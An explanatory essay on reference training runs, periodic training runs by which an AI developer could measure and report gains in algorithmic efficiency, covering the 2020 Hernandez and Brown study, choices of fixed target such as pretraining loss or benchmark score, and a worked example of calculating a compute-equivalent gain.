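# Reference training runs as a reported measure of an AI developer's algorithmic efficiency

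## What a reference training run is and why it might be reported

A reference training run is a training run that an AI developer carries out to measure how efficient its methods are. The developer trains a model with its current methods until the model reaches a fixed target, such as a given score on a test, and records how much computation this took. Some months later, it repeats the run with the methods it uses by then. If the later run needs a quarter of the computation, the methods have become four times as efficient, regardless of how many chips the company has bought in between. No developer appears to publish a series of such figures. The idea draws on a measurement that two OpenAI researchers made in 2020 and a metric that governance researchers proposed in 2026.

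A reference training run is meant to help outsiders tell why a new model outperforms its predecessor. The developer may have used more computation to train it, or may have trained it better, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. OpenAI's figures from November 2026 illustrate the problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models as far back as GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error when it predicts held-out data, meaning text that the developer kept out of training. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to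 the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it would be 2 and 4 in these two cases. Lower is better for both measures. Developers later use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant, but the loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

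Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses OpenAI had measured for its models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The chart plots loss against date, so larger training runs or better methods could have produced the bend. Raschka welcomed the disclosure but wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve, also plotted against time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that labs rarely share this kind of data.

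An evaluator with inside access can learn more, though the work takes time. In autumn 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses AI models independently of their makers, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal performance data, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Readers outside the company can see little of the evidence for these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR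 had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### The quantities involved

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. The recipe is everything else a developer chooses about training, including the model's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters), the data, the schedule and the later training stages.

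For any one recipe, loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and researchers call the fitted relation a scaling law. In its simplest form it is a power law,

L(C) = a · C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to several runs of the recipe. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11 percent. The practical value of such a curve is that it allows an estimate for runs that nobody has made, including how much compute an old recipe would need to match a new model.

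Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a recipe needs to reach a given target. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, describes an improvement as a shift of the whole curve to the left: the new recipe gets to the same level of capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain, which laboratories also call a compute multiplier:

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new.

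Here C_old is the compute the baseline recipe (an older or a public one) needs to reach the target, and C_new is the compute the new recipe needs to reach the same target. Suppose last year's recipe took 10²¹ FLOP and this year's takes 2.5 × 10²⁰. The gain is 4, which is a 75 percent reduction in compute. Percentages become awkward when progress is fast, because gains of 10 and 20 are reductions of 90 and 95 percent. Readers can interpret either figure only if they know the baseline and the target.

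Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. If the developer in the example now trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount that last year's recipe would have needed for an equally good model. This calculation applies a gain measured in a small run to a large one, which is valid only if the two curves are parallel on a logarithmic scale. They are not always parallel, because some improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones.

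The word "algorithmic" in these terms is a little misleading because the recipe includes the data. A developer that filters its training text better will show a higher algorithmic efficiency even if it has not changed the model or the optimizer.

### The measurement of 2020

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, turned the idea into an experiment. They observed that machine-learning papers mostly present progress as a new record, such as one more percentage point of accuracy, and ignore how much compute it took. Computer scientists judge a sorting method by how many operations it needs. Hernandez and Brown proposed to treat neural networks the same way, by holding performance constant and tracking the fall in the compute needed to reach it.

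Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They put it at 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They then trained later classifiers from scratch, mostly using public re-implementations with the suggested settings, and recorded how many epochs each one took to match or beat AlexNet. An epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training images. Compute was proportional to the product of operations per image, images per epoch, and number of epochs. Six of the classifiers held the record for efficiency at some point.

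| Classifier | Year | Epochs to reach the target | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy with about one twenty-second of the epochs and half the operations per image, a 44-fold reduction in compute over seven years. This means the compute needed for that accuracy halved about every 16 months. Moore's law at its original pace would have improved hardware by a factor of 11 over the same period. More accurate classifiers were not always more efficient, since VGG-11 ended up much more accurate than AlexNet but needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

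Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the factor of 44 is sensitive to the details of training. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy by epoch 62 and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28 epochs. If its training had stopped at epoch 62, the measured efficiency gain would have been a factor of 30. For the newer models, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule by which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) shrinks during training. This often raised a model's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four while its final accuracy stayed about the same. Such choices can therefore change the result by as much as a year or two of real progress would.

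Hernandez and Brown thought that the method underestimated efficiency gains overall. Nobody had tuned the later models to reach AlexNet's level quickly, whereas AlexNet was built solely for that. The method also counts gains only after some model has reached the target, so it leaves out whatever advance made the target reachable. Efficiency rose faster on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 model matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. Because they had data on so few tasks, Hernandez and Brown left open how far any of these rates would apply to other parts of AI.

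In a section they called more speculative than the rest, they combined the efficiency gain with growth in hardware and spending. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, and efficiency improved 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives an increase in effective compute of about 7.5 million-fold.

Hernandez and Brown had policymakers in mind. Experts disagreed widely about how much progress to expect, and a regular measure could ground the debate in evidence and help governments decide how much money and attention to give AI. If efficiency began to improve by only a factor of 2 every five years, they wrote, that would be a widely understandable sign of a slowdown. An OpenAI blog post on the same study compared adjusting FLOPs for efficiency gains to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in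 2012. According to the post, closer attention to efficiency would give policymakers accurate intuitions about what AI capabilities cost to deploy and how those costs change.

Hernandez and Brown hoped that reporting efficiency would become a norm, and OpenAI announced that it would publicly track efficiency records, starting with ImageNet and translation. The tracker accepted submissions from anyone and ranked published models. It could not measure the efficiency of a company's unpublished methods, which are the ones that matter for frontier companies.

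Researchers can still repeat the exercise where recipes are public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one open recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. With runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found a gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better models. The experiment is small by industry standards, but it supports counting data as part of the recipe.

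At the frontier, outsiders have to infer algorithmic progress from finished models. They estimate how much compute went into each, choose a measure of capability, and fit a trend. Companies often do not disclose the compute, and models reach the top scores on benchmarks too quickly for a benchmark to cover many years. Epoch AI's newsletter collects such estimates for pretraining, which range from about 1.1× to about 300× a year. Its own best guess, with later training stages included, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates 16× to 60× a year for models of 2023 to 2025, where the standard earlier estimate was about 3×. Over two years, 3× a year compounds to 9× and 60× a year to 3,600×. People inside the companies have also offered guesses.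 *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the rate at "maybe ~4x/year". He may have had good data, but his guess does not come with a baseline or a target.

### From a proposed metric to a dedicated run

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies calculate the figure themselves. It puts forward 14 metrics for tracking the use of AI to do AI research and the effects of that use. Metric 5, "compute efficiency improvements", is the percentage by which the compute needed for a given level of performance on capability evaluations has fallen since the year before. If a fixed benchmark score takes half the compute it took last year, efficiency has doubled. The figure could describe one company or the whole industry, and ideally it would cover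 both training and inference (running a finished model). It is an indirect measure of automation. Chan and colleagues would expect large, sustained efficiency gains as one sign that AI systems are producing better algorithms and data at a growing pace.

They rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high, depending on whether a company has to run new evaluations and train new systems for it. They rate its sensitivity as low to moderate. A leading company might be glad to advertise its efficiency, a lagging one would hesitate, and an industry-wide average would not expose any single company. The sensitivity rating dates from March 2026 and looks too low after the events of that autumn. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures took some consideration because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and the same worry was behind Anthropic's redactions.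 A single ratio reveals less than a loss curve or an internal research record, so the rating may still hold for metric 5 if companies report only the ratio.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of the metric. It relies on evaluations, which saturate and which different people set up in different ways. It also doesn't measure the best attainable performance. The compute needed to reach 50 percent on a benchmark could fall every year while the best attainable score stayed at 75 percent. Nor does it separate gains due to better algorithms, better data and the growth of training compute itself. Although the metric is meant to exclude the effect of compute growth, that growth can still affect it because some improvements yield larger gains at larger scale. In one case cited in a footnote, 30 times the compute made the gain about four times as large.

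Chan and colleagues propose this quantity and suggest that companies should track it, but they do not propose a dedicated training run. They say that accurate estimates could require a company to train additional systems that it will not use in production. They treat this as a cost, which a company might reduce by concentrating on the later training stages, and they add that incomplete estimates from existing runs would still be informative. A reference training run is a stricter idea, in which the developer trains towards the same target at regular intervals, solely for measurement, and reports the compute used each time.

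This costs more but removes a good deal of guesswork. A company that relies on its production models has to compare runs of different sizes and purposes, and extend the old recipe's scaling curve to the level of the new model. With a reference run, it observes C_new directly and takes C_old from the previous report. Growth in the company's production compute does not enter the calculation. The gain still includes the effects of both algorithms and data, and it applies mainly to runs of the size the developer tested.

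The closest published method to a reference run is in Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In its invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The natural calculation is to read off the 2025 scaling curve how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is about 3. Davidson would have the company also train a model with the 2026 methods and only the 2025 amount of compute. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5. A reference run instead fixes the performance and counts the compute needed to reach it, but both methods measure the horizontal distance between the same two scaling curves, at somewhat different points. Davidson also guesses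 that AI companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and argues that they should publish data of this kind. If the guess is right, a reference run would add less to a developer's costs than it seems to.

A regulator could use the reported gain to review legal thresholds, since more capable models can be trained below a fixed FLOP threshold as efficiency rises. An evaluator could use it to check a suspected acceleration without first spending weeks inside the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reference figures from before and after would have given both sides a common measurement, although they could not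 have shown how much of a gain came from AI and how much from staff. Developers could use the figure too. Pachocki has proposed that they adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer that accepted such limits would want to forecast when it will reach the next one, which requires knowing its efficiency gains as well as its compute budget.

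## What to hold fixed: an architecture, a prediction loss or a benchmark score

A developer that wants to repeat the same test every few months has to decide what to hold fixed. It could keep one model's architecture and size, and retrain that model until it matches its old result. It could accept any model that reaches a certain pretraining loss, or any finished model that reaches a certain benchmark score. Or it could fix the compute and report how good a model that compute produces. The choice determines which improvements count towards the reported gain, and the effect can be large because much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 came from training stages that pretraining loss does not cover.

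### A fixed architecture and size

Suppose a developer trains a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and records its final loss. For each later report, it trains a model with the same layers and number of parameters, using current data, optimizer and schedule, and stops when the loss matches the old one. Because the architecture is unchanged, each token takes the same compute in both runs, so the gain is the old run's token count divided by the new run's. If the new run matches the old loss after 8 billion tokens, the gain is 2.5.

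The run takes little compute, and an auditor can check it by counting parameters and tokens. It comes close to a controlled experiment on data and training procedure.

Holding the architecture fixed leaves out architectural gains entirely. Every gain that Hernandez and Brown tabulated in 2020 came with a new classifier, so a series that kept AlexNet's architecture would have missed them all. In Patel and Han's experiment with language models, a fixed architecture would have kept the larger gain, which came from better data, but lost whatever part of the gain from better models came from architecture. The design also rules out changes in model size, so the developer can't switch to a smaller model, even though better data might let one reach the old loss with less compute.

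The omission probably grows over time. A developer tunes its optimizer and data for the models it currently builds, and after three years those settings may suit the old architecture badly. The reported gain would then understate even the improvement in data and optimizer. A fixed-architecture measurement is therefore more useful as a supplement, to show where a gain came from, than as the main figure.

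### A fixed pretraining loss

With a loss target, the developer may change anything about pretraining, including the architecture and model size. The developer tests the model on held-out text and records how much compute it took to reach the chosen loss. This requires no prompts, tools or grading of answers. Loss also falls smoothly, so it reflects modest improvements in the recipe that might not change a benchmark score.

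Pachocki makes the case for loss as a general measure of ability. He thinks the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. (Claude Shannon proved that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well.) If he is right, progress in prediction should carry over to most of what models do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises the practical advantages he sees. Loss expresses broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than a benchmark. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has yet devised a test for, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

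Pachocki supported the argument with the losses of 13 models, which OpenAI measured on one held-out set from its own codebase. The loss is about 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (the newest released model in the series) and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026. The geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 40 percent for GPT-4o to about 48 percent for the unreleased model. Raschka pointed out that the loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, but found it fascinating how well it still correlates with perceived performance in real use.

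That correlation is not guaranteed. Du and colleagues (2024) note that the probability of a correct answer y to a question x is

p(y|x) = exp(−ℓ(y|x)),

where ℓ(y|x) is the model's loss on that particular answer. Pretraining loss is an average over a whole body of text, most of which has little to do with the question. Du and colleagues studied how the two relate on 12 tasks, using models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They kept the text, the tokenization (the way of cutting text into tokens) and the architecture the same throughout. A developer that makes reference runs for several years will change at least some of these, so it cannot assume that a given loss will go with the same abilities in every report.

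#### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with examples of models that predict text equally well but differ widely in ability. He measures ability with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The table gives Kaplan's figures as 机器之心 reports them. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts and in different units, so losses can be compared only within one company.

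| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
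| Internal model, August 2026 (Anthropic) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points, compared with a gain of 9.5 points between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Similarly, Anthropic's internal model of August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Across larger differences, lower loss does go with a higher score, since every 2026 model in the table has a far lower loss and a far higher score than its predecessors from the same company. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

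Reinforcement learning is the main reason for the gap. The developer has the model attempt tasks, grades the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 learned this way to work through a problem at length before answering. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model its knowledge and the later stages as giving it access to that knowledge. The developer measures pretraining loss before these later stages, so two products built on equally good predictors have the same loss however much reinforcement learning each receives. Measuring the loss afterwards would hardly help, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers rather than accurate prediction of other people's text.

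Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although almost three years separate them. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. OpenAI may well have become more efficient at pretraining in those years too, because a company can hold its loss steady while using much less compute to reach it. A loss target would have measured only that pretraining progress.

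Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much improvement a loss target misses. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear function that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date, and the fit is good (R² = 0.90). At the same loss, a model released a year later scores 6.9 points higher (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that pace remains when loss is held constant. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The 52 percent is a share of index points, so it would not be correct to apply it to a compute-equivalent gain.

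Kaplan objects to loss as the basis for a limit, but he calls loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit fails if a developer can keep improving its models without reaching it, whereas an efficiency measure only has to be clear about what it includes. Reinforcement learning cannot affect a measure based on pretraining loss, which is an advantage for a developer that wants to know how fast its pretraining is improving. A report that uses loss must call the result a gain in pretraining efficiency and nothing broader. It must also state at which point in training the developer measured the loss, because developers can mix next-token prediction into later stages.

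The held-out text needs to be chosen as carefully as the target value. OpenAI's set contains only code and is small, as the company acknowledges. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else, and critics suggested this might explain part of OpenAI's curve. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because the choice of text made little difference when Ivanov calculated losses on three mixtures of three datasets each. The mixtures covered web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. Results from single datasets agreed less consistently, which is a reason to build the target from several kinds of text. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the loss per token, so a developer that changes its tokenizer has to correct for this even in its own series.

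### A fixed benchmark score

The developer could instead take a model through every stage of training and count all the compute used to bring the finished model to a given score. Of the four designs, this is the closest to what most people mean by better methods. Epoch AI applies the same idea when it uses the scores and training compute of frontier models to estimate how much of their improvement came from better software. A reference run would replace that statistical estimate with a direct count, but the count would depend on a test.

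A benchmark stops being useful for measuring progress once models score near its maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a typical case, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. Guessing gives 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting the score. Models have since come close to the maximum on much harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI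 research are also getting harder to measure.

Saturation harms a reference run less than it harms a leaderboard, because the target is an old score that the best models have surpassed. The target should be in a range where the score still responds to ability. MMLU's usable range is 25 to about 93 percent, with a midpoint near 59. Near the midpoint, a somewhat better model answers noticeably more questions correctly, whereas at 90 percent the result depends on a few doubtful questions. Scores also vary by chance, with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions. At 60 percent, that is 3.5 percentage points with 200 questions and 1.1 with 2,000. A developer that stops training as soon as a short test shows the target score will therefore sometimes stop on a lucky result.

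The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports its coding scores for combinations of model and harness, such as GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex or Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Those two scored about the same, at 67 points. When OpenAI released Astra it also updated Codex, and it reported that the two together completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't tell how much of that speedup came from the model. If a developer improves its harness between two reports, its next reference model will need less training to reach the target, and the harness's contribution will be counted as progress in the training recipe. The developer should therefore freeze the harness and the prompts along with the test questions.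 Like a frozen architecture, a frozen harness will eventually suit new models badly, so it needs an expiry date too.

#### Compute spent on answering

Reasoning models usually do better when they can write more before answering, so a developer can substitute compute at answering time for training compute. Models with similar scores vary greatly in how much they write. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, GPT-6 Astra scored within a few points of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5, but it used a third as many tokens as Sol and a fifth as many as Opus 5.

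Adding the compute spent on the test to the total is not enough to account for longer answers, because the test uses so little compute compared with training. A model uses roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. For a model with 10 billion parameters that took 10²² FLOP to train, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵. A test of 1,000 questions with the longer answers uses 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.02 percent of the training compute. The developer could therefore let the model think ten times as long and reach the target with a much smaller training run, and the extra thinking would barely change the total. Every question from users would also need that extra compute.

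The target therefore has to include a cap on the compute per answer. For example, it could be a score of 60 percent on a given test with at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per question. A cap in tokens is simpler but favours large models, which use more compute per token. Under a compute cap, a recipe that teaches the model to reason more concisely gets credit, because the model can do more within the cap. A developer that wants to show the trade-off between training compute and compute per answer can report the training compute needed at two different caps.

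#### Which test, and what it leaves open

Different tests rank recipes differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but behind by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. A company that had concentrated on mathematics would show a larger gain on a mathematics target than on a coding one. A combined index reduces this effect but is harder to reproduce. Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's version. In its comparison, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A target such as "a score of 150 on the capabilities index" is usable only if the developer specifies the version of the index, the benchmarks in it and the testing conditions.

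A fall in the compute needed to reach an old level of performance also doesn't show how far the best models can go, as Chan and colleagues acknowledged of their own metric. The best models can improve while that compute stays the same, if a new method makes very large runs much better but does nothing for a model at the target level. The same is true of a loss target, and the remedy for either kind of target is to publish the best result of the developer's production models next to the reference figure.

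### A fixed amount of compute

The remaining design holds training compute fixed instead. For every report, the developer trains the best model it can with, say, 10²¹ FLOP and publishes the model's loss or score. Davidson's suggestion that a company train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute is a version of this.

Fixing the training budget has practical advantages. The developer knows the cost beforehand and cannot miss the target. It also knows when training will end, so it can plan the learning rate properly. Models improve markedly when the learning rate shrinks towards the end of training, so a developer with a loss target has to guess the length of the run or do several runs of different lengths. A fixed budget can also show whether the performance attainable with it has risen, up to the highest level the developer's test can measure.

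The drawback is that the result comes in units of loss or in points, and most readers cannot tell whether a fall in loss of 0.05 is a lot. To turn it into a compute-equivalent gain the developer needs the old recipe's scaling curve. If that curve is a simple power law with exponent −b, the gain is

compute-equivalent gain = (L_old / L_new)^(1/b),

where L_old and L_new are the losses of the old and new recipes at the same compute. The exponent makes small differences important. With b = 0.05, a fall in loss of 3.4 percent corresponds to a gain of 2. If the true value of b were 0.04 the same fall would mean a gain of 2.4, and at 0.06 it would be 1.8. A developer that publishes only the converted figure is asking readers to trust its curve, so it should publish the loss and the value of b as well. For benchmark scores the conversion is less certain still, since a score does not follow a power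 law and flattens out near the top.

### Choosing, combining and replacing targets

The choice depends on the question that the report has to answer.

| Question | What to hold fixed | What to state with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Are data, optimizer and schedule improving? | Architecture, size and loss | Number of parameters and tokens |
| Is pretraining as a whole becoming more efficient? | Loss on several kinds of held-out text | Source of the texts, and the point in training at which the developer measured the loss |
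| Is a model of a given ability becoming cheaper to train? | Benchmark score after all stages | Test version, harness, prompts and cap on compute per answer |
| How good a model does a given budget buy? | Training compute | Loss, score and the curve used for conversion |

For a developer starting a series, a loss target is the most dependable first choice, since it takes little compute to test and can be measured precisely. Making or checking a claim about the company's overall progress also requires a benchmark target, and the need grows with the share of compute that the company puts into reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues write that metrics of AI research are most useful in combination, because one can make up for another's weaknesses. If a company reports a gain of 3 on the loss target and 9 on the benchmark target, its later training stages have probably improved a good deal.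 Dividing 9 by 3 does not give their exact contribution, because the way to reach the score with the least compute may involve stopping pretraining at a different loss. If the two figures agree, the simpler loss figure is enough for most purposes.

One run can supply both figures if the developer records the compute at which the model passes the loss target and then continues to the later stages of training. This will somewhat overstate the compute needed to reach the loss target, because the learning rate will still be high at that point. The overstatement matters little if the developer measures the same way every time.

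No target lasts indefinitely. A benchmark stops being a useful target once its questions leak into training data, and held-out text can leak in the same way. Fast progress also makes a target less useful, because the run needed to reach it shrinks. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, a target that takes 10²¹ FLOP today will take 10¹⁸ in three years, and a run that small may have little bearing on the models the company sells. A developer can decide in advance when to replace the target, for example once the run takes less than a hundredth of the compute it took at the start.

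To join the new series to the old one, the developer has to train to both targets with the same recipe at least once. It can then multiply the gains, much as statistical offices link price indices when they change the basket of goods. Suppose the compute needed to reach the old target falls from 10²¹ FLOP in 2026 to 4 × 10¹⁹ in 2028, a gain of 25. The 2028 recipe needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a new, harder target, and by 2029 that has fallen to 2.5 × 10²⁰, a gain of 4. The linked gain from 2026 to 2029 is 25 × 4 = 100.

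The multiplication assumes that the recipe would have improved by the same factor on either target. Testing this requires two overlapping reports. If the developer keeps its 2027 recipe working and also trains it to the new target, it can compare the gain from 2027 to 2028 on both targets. If the recipe improved by a factor of 5 on the old target and 8 on the new one, the linked series has a break, which the developer should mark on the chart while publishing both figures.

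When the developer switches to a new held-out text, it can find the equivalent target without extra training. It measures a set of saved models on the old and new texts and reads off which loss on the new text corresponds to the old target. Ivanov found that losses on different mixtures are strongly correlated, which suggests that this will work reasonably well.

Benchmarks need a model of the tests themselves. The Epoch index rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing. As the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, it places models and benchmarks on one scale and can estimate a model's ability from any subset of the tests. In a common form of the theory, the expected score of a model with ability θ on a test with difficulty d is

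score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − d))),

where k describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If the old test has a difficulty of 130 and k is 0.1, a target of 60 percent corresponds to an ability of about 134. On a new test with a difficulty of 140 and the same k, a model of that ability would score about 36 percent, and this is the equivalent target. The calculation treats ability as a single quantity. Lee's separate figures for mathematics and software engineering show that it is not quite one, so a developer should replace a coding test with another coding test, and keep the fitted difficulties fixed after the changeover.

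## Running the test, counting the compute and calculating the gain

After choosing a target, a developer must estimate how much compute the baseline and current recipes each need to reach it. Stopping a single run as soon as it reaches the target gives a poor estimate, because the learning rate is still high and the run may have reached the target by chance. A developer gets a more reliable estimate by completing several runs of different sizes for each recipe, drawing a curve through their results and reading off the compute at the target. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide which computation to count.

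### The procedure

Before running the test, the developer freezes the target, the held-out text and the program that computes the loss. It also writes down its rules for counting compute, so that the result can't influence them. Suppose the target is a pretraining loss of 2.50.

Next, the developer sets the baseline. It trains models with last year's recipe at several compute budgets, plots loss against compute, and finds that the recipe reaches a loss of 2.50 with 10²¹ FLOP. It keeps the code, data and software versions so that it can repeat one of these runs later. The old recipe needs to be as well tuned as the new one, because a poorly tuned baseline would inflate every later gain. Better schedules alone made a large difference in Hernandez and Brown's measurements. A small error in the baseline figure matters less for the trend. If 10²¹ is 10 percent too high, every gain in the series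 is 10 percent too high, but the ratio between one report and the next is still right.

The developer then uses the current recipe to train a scaling ladder, a series of models with different compute budgets. Each run has its own model size and number of tokens, and its learning-rate schedule ends when the run does.

| Compute of the run (FLOP) | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 2.59 |
| 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.52 |
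| 4 × 10²⁰ | 2.45 |
| 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.39 |

The target lies between the second run and the third. Because loss falls by a similar amount with each doubling of compute, the developer interpolates on the logarithm of compute:

log C_new = log C₁ + (log C₂ − log C₁) · (L₁ − L_target) / (L₁ − L₂),

where C₁ and L₁ are the compute and loss of the smaller run, and C₂ and L₂ those of the larger one. The target is 0.02 below the first loss, and the two losses are 0.07 apart, so the answer is two sevenths of the way along:

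C_new = 2 × 10²⁰ × 2^(2/7) ≈ 2.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP

compute-equivalent gain = 10²¹ / (2.44 × 10²⁰) ≈ 4.1.

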